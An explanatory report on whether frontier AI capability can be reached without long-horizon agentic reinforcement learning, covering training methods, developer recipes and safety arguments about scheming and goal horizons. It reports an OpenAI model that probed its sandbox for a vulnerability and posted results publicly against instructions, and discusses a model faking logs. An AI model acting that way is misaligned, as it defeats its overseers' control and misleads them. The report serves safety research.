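# Whether frontier AI capability can be reached without long-horizon agentic reinforcement learning

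## The question and the kinds of horizon it turns on

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by having it attempt tasks, scoring each attempt, and making high-scoring behaviour more probable. Since late 2024 AI developers have used RL to build their strongest language models, first by rewarding answers reached through long written reasoning and then by rewarding success on tasks that take many tool calls. People usually call the second kind long-horizon agentic RL. It is an open empirical question whether a developer could reach the same capability without it, and part of the disagreement comes from people using "horizon" and "capability" to mean different things.

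The question interests people who worry about AI risk because many of them would rather train models on short tasks with checkable results, which they expect to be easier to supervise. Some also worry about what models learn from long episodes. An episode is one complete attempt at a task during training, after which the grader scores the model. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his report *Scheming AIs*, thinks that training on episodes as long as a month makes a model at least somewhat more likely to acquire goals that extend past the episode's end, though he describes part of his reasoning as a hazy intuition. But developers compete, and they may not use the safer method if it yields a much weaker model. Whether the safety argument affects what developers do therefore depends partly on the size of the capability gap.

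### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses the most text. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across a huge fixed corpus, much of it from the web. Developers call the next stage, which uses curated data, midtraining. The term has no standard meaning, but *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as an intermediate phase, shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning, that mixes general text with specialised material such as code, mathematics and text written as instructions. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang et al., 2025) reports that developers also use it to strengthen reasoning and to let models handle longer inputs.

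Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to reproduce example answers, with no trial and error. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is hard to get enough good examples. RL avoids this shortage because it needs only a way to score the model's outputs. Early RL on language models scored single answers by how much people liked them.

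Long-reasoning RL also scores single answers, but the model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, without acting on an outside environment. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes training an early version, R1-Zero, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per attempt, later raised to 65,536. DeepSeek rewarded the model for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format, but did not grade the reasoning itself.

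In agentic RL, an episode has many turns. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. At each turn, the model sees the task and the full history of its actions and their results. It chooses an action, such as a tool call or a terminal command, and the environment returns a new observation. The episode ends after at most a fixed number of turns, and a checker then scores the whole sequence.

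The order is looser in practice than this suggests. DeepSeek skipped SFT for R1-Zero. For R1, it ran SFT on a few thousand examples, then RL, then SFT again on a set that included the better outputs from the model at that stage, then more RL.

### How one update works

DeepSeek used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which is simple enough to follow by hand. The trainer takes one question and has the current model attempt it several times (16, in DeepSeek's case). A checker gives each attempt a reward; say 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The trainer then works out each attempt's "advantage", meaning how far its reward lies above or below the group's average:

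advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The trainer adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the correct attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable. If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been about +3.9, so a rare success has more influence on the update than a common one. The training method limits how far the model moves in two ways. It removes the incentive to change a token's probability beyond a set ratio in a single update, and it penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions, or 512 attempts, per step.

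With only a final reward, GRPO gives a whole attempt a single number, its advantage, however long the attempt is. *ReMaRL* (2026), which uses the same algorithm on a different type of language model, states that all the actions in one attempt share the same advantage. If the model took a wrong turn, noticed, and still reached the right answer, the update makes both the wrong turn and the recovery more probable. Working out which steps earned the reward is called credit assignment. GRPO doesn't do this within an attempt here, and relies on errors averaging out over many attempts.

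If every attempt in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes no learning signal, a limitation of the method that *RePO* (2025) notes. This happens when a task is far too easy or far too hard for the model. A model that never finishes a day-long task therefore learns nothing from a reward for finishing it. Long-horizon RL with a final reward can begin only once earlier stages, or practice on shorter tasks, have produced a model that succeeds some of the time.

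### Four things called horizon

In the most literal sense, a horizon is the length of an episode, which depends on the unit used to measure it. Zhang and colleagues count a model's entire response as one action, so RL on single answers has a horizon of 1 and only agentic RL has a longer one. By that convention, a 65,000-token attempt at a mathematics problem has a horizon of 1, although measured in tokens it is longer than many agentic episodes.

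The optimisation horizon is the number of a model's later steps that can affect the reward credited to an earlier one. Carlsmith describes a long case in which the update a model receives for an action depends on the action's consequences a full month later, so training directly penalises ignoring them. Under GRPO with a final reward, the optimisation horizon is the whole episode. A trainer can shorten it without shortening the episode. One way is to score each step separately (a process reward, as opposed to an outcome reward for the final result) and credit each score only to its own step, which reduces the optimisation horizon to one step even in a 60-step episode. Another is to discount later rewards. At a discount factor of 0.95 per step, a reward that arrives 60 steps after an action counts for about 5% of its original value.

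A task's horizon is how long it takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced a measure of models based on task horizon. METR describes its current method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals to attempt well over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length. The model's time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. This is an average over very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, yet among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded on roughly a third and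 always failed on another third.

METR says explicitly that its time horizon does not measure how long an AI works by itself; agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. Repetition does not make a task long either. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as a one-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up. METR's typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed.

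In the original paper, OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of around 110 minutes. By the spring of 2026 the tasks were no longer hard enough to measure newer models well, and METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's revision in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says the revision added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The new values are available here only third-hand, through *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). It cites a report by The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a human about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

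Task horizon and episode length can differ greatly. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that when Astra had to answer without writing out any reasoning, its 50% horizon was between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly everything in the test set, but it means that half an hour of human work can correspond to an episode with hardly any tokens.

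The last sense of horizon is how far ahead the trained model's goals reach. Carlsmith distinguishes this from episode length. A month-long episode puts no direct pressure on a model to care about anything after the month, because no update can depend on what happens then. He still expects some effect, because such a model gets more practice at reasoning about distant consequences and probably predicts them better, and both would make long-range goals easier to form. Short episodes don't guarantee short-range goals either. A company that wants a model to maximise next year's profit cannot wait a year to score each attempt, but it can score a few minutes of behaviour by how likely that behaviour seems to lead to profit in a year. This may give the model a long-range goal, or it may fail and produce a model that aims to please the assessor.

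Two invented examples show how a task can be long in one of the four senses and short in another. In one, a model writes a mathematical proof in a single answer of 50,000 tokens. In the other, it fixes a software bug in 60 tool calls, most of them to open files and run tests.

| | Proof | Bug fix |
|---|---|---|
| Episode length | 50,000 tokens, 1 turn | 15,000 tokens, 60 turns |
| Optimisation horizon | All 50,000 tokens, if only the finished proof earns a reward | All 60 turns if only the final test result earns a reward; 1 turn if a grader scores each call separately and credits only that call |
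| Task horizon | A day for a mathematician | 40 minutes for a programmer |
| Reach of the model's goals | Not fixed by any of the above | Not fixed by any of the above |

The proof takes more tokens and more human time, but the bug fix takes more turns. A rule against training on many-turn episodes would therefore forbid the bug fix, which takes a person 40 minutes, and allow the proof, which takes a day.

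### Two restrictions on training

In this report, a strict restriction excludes both long-reasoning RL and agentic RL. It leaves pretraining, midtraining, SFT and RL on short answers. A moderate restriction allows long-reasoning RL but excludes agentic RL that rewards the model over a whole task. It would permit the proof above. It would also permit the bug fix if the trainer scored each tool call separately and credited it only with its own score. Of the two, only the moderate restriction allows the training used for DeepSeek's R1-Zero.

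Both rules apply only to training, so the developer can still give the finished model tools and let it work for hours. Carlsmith describes a similar possibility, in which engineers assemble an agent from trained components without any update that depends directly on whether the agent achieves its user's long-term goals.

Either rule also needs a clause on whether the developer may train on text that an unrestricted model wrote. Along with R1, DeepSeek published several smaller models that it had made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs or token probabilities of another. Another developer that distilled R1 would run no long-reasoning RL of its own, so it would comply with the letter of the strict restriction while depending on a model that the restriction forbids. If the rule bars such data, it has to do so for midtraining as well as SFT, since curated collections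 of code and mathematics could easily include model-written solutions.

This gives four policies, and the answer may differ among them. A developer might keep up under the moderate rule but fall far behind under the strict one. It might also keep up under the strict rule, but only while someone else's unrestricted model supplies the data.

### Two senses of frontier capability

The answer also depends on which capabilities the developer has to match. Frontier capability can mean skill at hard, short problems, such as a competition mathematics question that fits in a paragraph and has an answer a program can check. A problem is "short" here if it requires no extended interaction, though the reasoning may be very long.

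The other sense of "horizon" is success at long tasks. METR's time horizon measures this on benchmark tasks, and some developers now publish figures from their own work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports OpenAI's estimates that in October 2026 agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research assignments and 35% of four-to-eight-hour ones without human intervention, up from 23% and 13% in March. The writer Ramez Naam argues from similar data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overstate the length of real research task an AI can accomplish. A benchmark horizon of about a week does seem hard to reconcile with a 35% success rate on work that takes less than a day, though the two figures measure different kinds of task. METR has mostly used self-contained tasks with automatic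 scoring, while OpenAI's are the messier assignments of a working laboratory.

In the second sense, frontier capability means success at long tasks, and the dispute is over whether only training on long tasks can produce that success. Assuming so would settle the question in advance, because no restricted developer could then reach the frontier. In its original paper, METR attributed the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, together with improvements in reasoning and tool use. A model could plausibly learn some of that on short problems, but recovering from a mistake made forty steps earlier is harder to practise in an episode that ends after one step. In the first sense, it would also be a mistake to dismiss agentic training as irrelevant to a mathematics score just because the test involves no tools, since practice on long tasks might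 improve short answers too.

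## The case that frontier capability requires long-horizon reinforcement learning

People who train agents often assume that a model learns to do long tasks by attempting them. *CoT-Proxy* (2026) calls RL "the main route to long-horizon agents", but it trains its own agents by imitation, which it describes as cheaper for anyone who has a stronger model to copy. *Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report from Moonshot AI, argues that it is better for models to learn by interacting with an environment than by imitating a fixed set of examples. In *Scaling to Long Horizons*, Taylor and Taylor (2026) start from the tasks they want AI to do, such as curing cancer. They estimate that the reading, notes and thinking behind Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would come to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, while current models can hold about a million at once.

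These sources mostly state the view without spelling out the steps. Filled in, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Long tasks need skills that short ones hardly use. The model has to explore when the way forward is unclear, notice that something it did much earlier was wrong, repair the damage without starting again, and remember its instructions throughout.
2. A model can practise these skills only in episodes long enough for an early mistake to cause trouble later.
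3. People have left few records of themselves using these skills. They publish the finished program or proof and throw away the dead ends. Even a full record would show how a person recovered from that person's mistakes, and a model makes different ones.
4. A stronger model could write the missing examples, but something had to teach that model first.
5. Trial and error needs only tasks and a way to score the results, so it can supply as much practice as the developer can pay for.
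6. A developer who wants frontier performance on long tasks therefore has to run RL on whole long tasks.

Long tasks depend heavily on a model's ability to recover from mistakes. Suppose a model makes a mistake on 1% of its steps, and any mistake it fails to repair ruins the task. With no ability to recover, it finishes a 60-step task 55% of the time and a 500-step task less than 1% of the time. If it learns to catch and repair nine in ten of its mistakes, its success rate on the 500-step task rises to about 61%. Real mistakes aren't independent, as this calculation assumes, but a skill that makes a modest difference on a short task can still determine whether a model finishes a long one.

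### Do these skills need long episodes?

The argument depends most on the claim that short episodes cannot teach these skills. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives that claim some support. OpenAI trained an internal model for long-running tasks and found that its models retained instructions less well over long attempts. When it trained the model specifically to retain instructions, the model followed them for longer. OpenAI doesn't say whether this training used RL or how long the training episodes were.

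The same post has an unwelcome example of persistence. OpenAI's earlier models tended to give up when they ran into the limits of their sandbox, the isolated computer in which a model works. The new model spent an hour looking for a vulnerability, found one, and used it to post its results to a public GitHub repository against its instructions. This was a safety failure, but it also shows the model exploring and recovering from setbacks as the argument describes. Because these are different models, we can't tell how much of the change came from longer training episodes.

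*Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports something closer to a direct test. Models that Moonshot trained by RL under a rigid token budget often failed to use a larger budget later, and cut their reasoning short on hard problems. Moonshot then alternated between two phases of training. In one, once the model solved a problem often enough, it earned a reward only for correct answers that stayed within a budget. In the other, it could write up to the full limit. This reduced output by 25 to 30% with almost no loss in performance. Training only on short reasoning could therefore do lasting harm, but a mixture of short and long episodes may be enough. The finding is about reasoning length, though, and may not carry over to the number of turns in an agentic task.

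Ross Taylor's own experience is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In 2023 he and colleagues at Meta ran RL with checkable rewards on Llama 2, which had a context window of only 4,096 tokens. By his account, the unpublished model beat GPT-4 on a mathematics benchmark but never learned to backtrack or to benefit from thinking longer, both of which DeepSeek-R1 later learned to do. He attributes the difference to better base models, more RL compute and larger context windows. Because all three changed at once, we can't tell how much the larger context window contributed.

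The claim about missing demonstrations is mostly right but somewhat overstated. For K2.5's pretraining, Moonshot gave extra weight to commit histories, bug reports and code reviews, which record programmers correcting themselves and each other. It also used recordings of people operating software. But a commit history leaves out what the programmer tried between commits, and few people record a week of work in enough detail for a model to learn from it.

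RL with a final reward only works if the model already succeeds some of the time, so trial and error can't fully replace examples either. Developers usually run SFT first, though *CoT-Proxy* cites a 2025 project by Cao and colleagues that trained the open model Qwen3-32B on software engineering tasks with RL alone. The base model had presumably learned enough before the RL began to succeed occasionally.

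### What developers actually do

Advocates can also point to what leading developers do. Moonshot has published a series of training recipes, each with more agentic training machinery than the last. For Kimi K2, in July 2025, it built a large pipeline to generate agentic training data, then ran a joint RL stage in which the model acted in real and synthetic environments.

K2.5 followed in early 2026. Moonshot first ran SFT on responses from earlier Kimi models and in-house expert models, so many of the examples came from models that had probably been through RL. It then trained K2.5 with RL, using a fixed rule to score the outcome of agentic tasks that had a checkable result. Each task had its own sandbox and tools, and the system could run up to 100,000 tasks at once.

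Moonshot also taught K2.5 to divide a task among several subagents working in parallel. The model that hands out the work, which Moonshot calls the orchestrator, receives this reward:

reward = λ₁ × (credit for starting subagents) + λ₂ × (share of subtasks finished) + (quality of the final result)

The orchestrator gets credit for starting subagents because it otherwise tends to settle into doing everything itself. The credit for finished subtasks stops it from starting subagents that achieve nothing. Moonshot reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so by the end only the final result counts. On WideSearch, a benchmark of broad web research, the swarm scored 79.0, compared with 72.7 for a single agent.

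Moonshot keeps the subagents' parameters fixed and leaves their steps out of the update because of the credit assignment problem, since the final answer doesn't show which subagents worked well. Taylor and Taylor add that the noise in each update grows with the length of the attempt, and that sparse rewards make it worse. Moonshot's approach keeps the long task and the final reward but shortens the chain of decisions that the reward has to cover.

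Episodes became much longer with K3 in July 2026. *Kimi K3* (2026) lists "million-token agentic RL with persistent rollout and sandbox states" among its advances. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, an outside engineer's reading of Moonshot's full technical report, explains that attempts at a million-token task finish at very different times, so waiting for the slowest would leave chips idle. The trainer therefore stops generating once a set fraction of attempts has finished, updates the model, and resumes the others in the next round. The system also has to freeze and restore each unfinished attempt's virtual computer, including its files and running programs. Saving one takes 133 milliseconds and resuming it takes 49. When an attempt ends, the grader can work on a disposable copy of the machine so that scoring doesn't disturb the original.

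Moonshot post-trains K3 in three stages. It starts with supervised fine-tuning, then uses RL to train nine separate models, one for each combination of three domains (general, agentic and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort. Finally, it distils all nine into the model it releases. Moonshot created about 51 million sandboxes across training and evaluation.

DeepSeek arrived at a similar design. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company trains a separate specialist for each domain, including mathematics, coding and agentic work, first by SFT and then by RL with GRPO. It then distills more than ten of these specialists into a single model, training that model on its own attempts so that its token probabilities move closer to those of the relevant specialist. DeepSeek adapted its RL system to handle million-token sequences, and built a platform that runs hundreds of thousands of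 sandboxes at once.

DeepSeek's cluster can interrupt any job at any moment, which creates an engineering problem only when episodes are long. If the system restarted interrupted attempts from the beginning, short attempts would be more likely to finish, and the model would gradually learn to write less. DeepSeek therefore saves every token as the model produces it and resumes interrupted attempts from the last saved token.

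Smaller developers have adopted much of this. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning, RL mostly on science and mathematics, twelve specialists (including a coding agent and an office-work agent), and a final distillation into one model. *Rufus-Air* (2026) also describes agentic RL in sandboxes, where a rule or another language model scores each whole attempt.

*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a partial exception in a family of open models unrelated to Moonshot's K2. Two of the models, with 32 and 36 billion parameters, went through midtraining and then SFT, with no RL stage. But the SFT examples came mainly from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, both trained with the recipes above, and the largest model in the family, with 375 billion parameters, did have an RL stage.

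The share of total compute that goes into agentic RL is much harder to establish than the order of the training stages. The closest the outside account of K3 comes to a figure is that Moonshot could keep a million-token RL experiment within a few hundred GPUs. That gives the rough size of one experiment, but not how many such experiments Moonshot ran or how long they took.

Closed developers generally reveal less. OpenAI confirms in its post that it trained a model for long-running tasks, but it doesn't describe the environments, rewards or episode length.

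### How long the training episodes are

The most direct public statement about episode length comes from Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview published on 2 June 2026, he said that "we" were not running RL over year-long attempts and that for now it was "over a week at most". He mentioned the figure in passing while discussing safety. He expected such training to produce models that grab short-term reward, and thought it less likely to produce models with ambitious long-range goals. He didn't say how common week-long episodes were, and it isn't clear whether "we" meant Google DeepMind or the whole industry.

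Seven weeks later, OpenAI wrote that the actions of long-running models may unfold over "hours, days, or even weeks". The sentence comes from a passage on monitoring models while they work, so it describes use. Even alongside Shah's remark, it does not show that OpenAI trains on episodes longer than a week. The two sides disagree, among other things, about how well a model performs on tasks longer than its training episodes.

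The most striking durations Moonshot reports also come from using models rather than training them. Kimi (2026), the launch post for K3, reports giving models up to 24 hours to speed up low-level GPU programs, and a 48-hour run in which K3 designed a small chip. The post says only that K3's training puts "particular emphasis on long-horizon, challenging tasks". It adds that, as a result, K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous.

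*Kimi K3* gives the length of a training episode in tokens, which can be roughly converted to hours. At an assumed 50 tokens per second, a model would need about five and a half hours to write a million tokens, and somewhat less if some of them are tool output that it only has to read. Slow tools would add time, but often not much, because in K3's case the model's own computation can take up about 98% of a sandbox's lifetime. A million-token episode therefore probably involves hours of active work, though pauses between training rounds could spread it over a longer period.

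By the same arithmetic, a week of continuous writing is about 30 million tokens, far more than K3 can hold. A week-long episode would need long waits, for instance while an experiment runs, or some way to continue past the limit. Taylor and Taylor describe one such method, compaction, in which the model summarises its work and continues from the summary. They say RL can train the summarising along with the task. This would also lengthen the optimisation horizon, because the final reward could depend on what the model kept in its first summary.

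### What follows from everyone doing it

Every leading developer with a public recipe uses long-horizon RL. This is good evidence that the method is worth using, but poor evidence about how far behind the next best method is, which a developer considering a restriction would need to know. If another method could produce an equally good agent for 20% more compute, competing developers would all still choose long-horizon RL, and the public record would look exactly as it does now. Their shared choice therefore doesn't show that long-horizon RL is necessary.

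The developers also read each other's reports and borrow what works, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each had compared the alternatives for itself. For example, DeepSeek-V4, K3 and Solar Open 2 all train specialists and then distil them into one model. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Rufus-Air's developers all offer sandboxes built on Firecracker, which is open-source virtual machine software.

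The improvement from K2 to K3 also can't show whether frontier capability requires long-horizon RL. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with K2's 1 trillion. Moonshot also changed the architecture and the training data, and says these changes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale. Any of these differences could have made K3 a better agent without longer RL episodes.

The results also vary with the type of task. In Moonshot's own comparison, K3 scored 42.0 on SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of long programming tasks, ahead of 35.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, K3 scored 43.5 without tools and Fable 5 scored 53.3. So training that heavily emphasizes long tasks can produce a leading result on them and still leave a model about ten points behind on hard short ones. This fits the view that long-horizon RL matters most for long tasks,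 but gives much less support to the broader claim that every kind of frontier capability requires it.

The best reply is that some of these developers have strong reasons to save compute and still use long-horizon RL. It is expensive because it needs huge numbers of sandboxes and a training system that can pause and restore unfinished work. Moonshot trained K2.5 on H800s, a chip that Nvidia had cut down for sale to China. DeepSeek designed V4 around efficiency. At a context of a million tokens, the larger V4 model needs 27% as much computation per token as V3.2.

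DeepSeek has also been willing to remove parts of its RL pipeline. For V4 it replaced V3.2's mixed RL stage entirely with distillation and dropped conventional reward models, which need large amounts of human annotation. But it kept RL for the specialists and extended its RL system to a million tokens. If DeepSeek had known of a shorter-horizon method that worked as well, it would have had a strong incentive to use it.

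I find this reply fairly persuasive against the idea that developers are overlooking a free substitute.

The case is weaker against substitutes that nobody has had a reason to develop. No competitor has needed to make short-episode training work for long tasks, because none has been barred from training on long episodes, and Moonshot and DeepSeek have meanwhile put a great deal of engineering into making long episodes more efficient. Moonshot's frozen subagents suggest that it may be possible to shorten the optimisation horizon somewhat while keeping the task long. But its orchestrator still learns from a reward for the whole task, so the moderate restriction would rule that training out.

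## The case that training on short episodes can keep up

The case for short training predates most of the agents it concerns. In 2022 the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that AI would be most useful for work with short-term goals, meaning work that people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a program that has to pass tests. A long-term goal, like maximising a company's value over a decade, needs a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until someone has carried it out. They doubt that a firm in which AI does everything would have much of an advantage over one with a human chief executive and AI engineers.

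Barak and Edelman argue that extra intelligence is worth little in long-range strategy because, beyond some distance, the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than a rule of thumb, as with the weather. They also think long-range training is inefficient. If a model gets a reward only after H steps, and each step has some chance of leading to a dead end, the chance of seeing any reward shrinks exponentially with H. They conclude that developers will train powerful systems on short-term objectives, as developers already did with next-token prediction.

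The point about training now looks weaker. In the discussion that followed, Barak predicted that a self-driving car would cross the United States by splitting the trip into many short drives. He did not expect anyone to train it with a reward only for reaching Los Angeles. But *Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning Can Suffice for Long-Horizon Interactive Agents* describes training coding agents in much the same way. After RL without extra signals for individual steps, the small open model Qwen3-14B topped the public leaderboard of AppWorld, a benchmark of long interactive coding tasks, in February 2026. Dead ends may be rarer than the 2022 argument suggests because a pretrained model starts out fairly competent and can recover from many mistakes.

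The essay also supports a training restriction less than it seems to. Barak and Edelman count writing a program that has to pass tests as a short-term task, even if the model works on it for a week. They argue against relying on systems that pursue goals over years, and that position is compatible with nearly all the agentic RL that developers now describe.

### Short thinking about distant things

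Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, found the essay's case against long-term systems unconvincing, but one remark in his reply supports short training more directly. He described most planning as "basically short-horizon behavior applied to long-horizon questions". A manager, for example, might spend an afternoon thinking about the next ten years to decide where to build a factory. A model could practise that kind of thinking in short episodes and get much of the knowledge it needs from pretraining. Christiano pointed out that language models already understood a good deal about how events unfold over long periods, even though they had learned by predicting the next token.

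Christiano also mentioned the view that almost all long tasks give plenty of early feedback to someone who knows what to look for. This view disagrees with the common belief that training costs rise in proportion to the horizon, and he did not fully endorse it.

Software offers some evidence that training on short episodes can keep up. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 models will succeed half the time on software tasks that would take a person years or decades, if the tasks are easy to check and need few new ideas. A model can write a large set of tests and keep changing the program until more of them pass, so it gets constant feedback on a project that would take a person months. One reply to the post suggested measuring such projects by how short each person's turn could be if an unlimited supply of people took turns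 working on them. A newcomer can pick a failing test, fix the fault and check that nothing else has broken, so a project of many months might need turns of only a few days.

The models that do this have probably had a lot of long-horizon RL. Their success suggests that some long tasks break up into short ones, but it can't show whether a model trained only on short tasks would do as well.

Christiano thought it a legitimate question how much "forming new concepts" or "coming to deeply understand an area" really involves longer horizons. For example, a programmer may spend four days learning an unfamiliar system and write nothing until the fifth. The second day's reading is hard to score by itself, and people taking turns would also do badly because each newcomer would have to learn the system again. If frontier research consists largely of such work, short training could fall behind even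 if Christiano is right about planning.

### Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith approaches the matter from safety. He asks whether AI that helps with alignment research needs long-term goals, and thinks that for much of the work, such as finding bugs or running short experiments, it doesn't. Some people object that making AI safe will require feats that are both long-range and beyond human ability, and that only an AI with long-range goals could perform them. Carlsmith doubts the last step. His argument has roughly these parts:

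1. The model can work out a plan that would succeed, and revise it as circumstances change.
2. It cares only about the reward for the plan or next step it has just proposed.
3. It can't seize control of the process that gives out the reward.
4. The people who score its proposals can recognise good ones, even if they could not have produced them.
5. The model's best way to earn reward is therefore to propose steps that really do lead towards the distant result.

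Carlsmith's example is someone who wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, and has no idea how. To fill in some details, suppose the model proposes buying the rights to a neglected medical patent. The person checks the patent, asks a lawyer, and scores the proposal that afternoon. A month later a rival challenges the patent. The model sees the news and proposes a response, which the person scores separately. The model is never rewarded for money that arrives in December, but it has to plan for December to earn a good score today, because the person scores each step by whether it seems likely to lead to the billion dollars. Carlsmith suggests we might think of such a model as a succession of separate agents, each concerned with a very short stretch of time.

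The task here spans a year, but training optimises one step at a time. The moderate restriction would permit this, and step-level training methods such as MONA use a similar idea.

Carlsmith's example adds no evidence on the disputed question of whether short training can make a model capable enough to find the plan. He is asking whether a very capable model must have dangerous goals, so he can assume that capability, but a developer has to produce it. Christiano's remark about planning is one reason to think short training can do so.

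Developers may also struggle to keep a model optimising only for immediate reward. Christiano describes how a developer might lengthen the horizon by accident. If a model fakes a log to make its code look better and the company finds out months later, the obvious remedy is to label the incident as bad behaviour and train on it. The reward then depends on what people discovered months after the action, and the model may learn only to avoid tampering that people would later catch. A rule that limits the optimisation horizon would therefore have to restrict such corrections, which developers would be reluctant to give up.

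Meeting the requirement that the model can't control its own reward is mostly a matter of security. A model at OpenAI spent an hour looking for a way around its sandbox, which suggests that developers can't take this security for granted.

### Where people can recognise a good step

Barak and Edelman point out that in theoretical computer science, verifying a solution is generally easier than finding one. Similarly, discovering quantum mechanics took generations of work, yet undergraduates can learn it. The difference in difficulty is probably largest when a proposal includes its own check, as a formal proof does.

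The case for short episodes is narrower in ordinary engineering. Christiano compares two ways to train a model that writes code. The developer can read the code and the model's explanation of it, or run the code and see what users report in the first hour. Christiano says running it is extremely helpful, and more so as the engineer gets better and the judge becomes less able to evaluate the engineer's decisions. He imagines people with no software expertise supervising a team of senior engineers who are building Amazon and care only about looking good today. Society's record in such cases does not reassure him. He thinks that when it goes well, it is because people have built up trust in experts over long periods, not because a layperson can settle an argument between two of them. Scoring each step alone would leave that long record out of the reward.

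Barak's answer is to require each proposal to include a prediction of a measurable gain. If an engineer claims that a change will make a website respond faster, others can test the claim without understanding the code. This helps with improvements that have a simple measure, but much less with deciding how to organise the code so that next year's changes will be easy.

Recognising a good step can even be harder than producing one when a rare flaw is enough to make the step bad. A careful programmer can avoid security holes by following a few strict habits, but a reviewer of 50,000 lines of someone else's code has to look for them everywhere.

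Carlsmith finds some comfort in how such supervision would fail. A model that can persuade people to reward unworkable plans will learn to produce plans that only look good, which is better than producing plans for an AI takeover. But a developer trying to compete would still have a weak product. The judges' skill therefore sets a rough limit on how much capability this training can add to what the model learned earlier.

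That limit can be severe. Suppose the billion-dollar plan needs one important decision a week, and any wrong choice ruins it. A person who judges correctly 99% of the time has a 59% chance of getting through a year. At 95%, the chance falls to about 7%. Most real decisions are easier to reverse, and the approach works much better when the model and its judges can notice a bad choice and undo it.

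### When a step's value shows months later

When results are a year away, a developer has to rely on someone's judgement of the model's early behaviour, and Carlsmith warns that such judgements are noisier than rewards based on actual outcomes. For example, a model's work may look likely to make a company successful in three years, while nobody can tell whether it will also do a lot of harm to others. He mainly worries that the developer might instil the wrong goal, but noisy judgements would also teach the skill less well. He notes that a developer can compromise by using real outcomes as far ahead as it is practical to collect them.

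This problem affects both kinds of developer. Rohin Shah says current training episodes last a week at most. A developer that trains on week-long episodes still gets no direct signal about results that appear after three months, so it has to judge early behaviour, as the restricted developer does. The restricted developer is directly disadvantaged only by consequences that appear after a step but before the other developer's episode ends, such as when a design choice in the first hour breaks something in the sixth.

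Much of the work people now want from agents falls within that range, which puts the restricted developer at a disadvantage. Training on tasks whose consequences appear within six hours might also teach a model caution that helps in work lasting a year.

### Which worries are empirical

Carlsmith lists four worries about his own argument and calls them all fair. The tasks that matter most for safety may be so hard that people can't check even the individual steps. Developers may not control a model's goals well enough to make it care only about short-term reward. Someone could fairly easily turn a powerful short-term system into a dangerous long-term one. And the approach may not compete with training long-horizon systems directly.

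Whether training on short episodes is competitive is an empirical question that researchers can already test on small models. They can also test whether people recognise good steps, one type of task at a time, by having reviewers score steps and later checking how well the scores predict the results. The worry about goals is empirical in principle, but nobody has a dependable way to read a model's goals from its behaviour or its parameters. Engineers already do a mild version of turning short-term systems into long-term ones whenever they put a model in a loop with tools. How dangerous the result would be is harder to establish, and whether to blame the training method for that danger is partly a matter of judgement, since, as Carlsmith notes, the wrong instruction can make many things dangerous.

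### Persistence rather than intelligence

An intermediate view is that training on long episodes adds persistence rather than intelligence. A model trained only on short episodes would understand as much and choose as well at any given moment, but it would lose track of the task or fail to repair its mistakes, so people would have to direct it more. For example, a model that makes mistakes on 1% of steps and repairs none of them would need a person to step in about five times in a 500-step task. Repairing nine in ten would reduce that to about once every two tasks.

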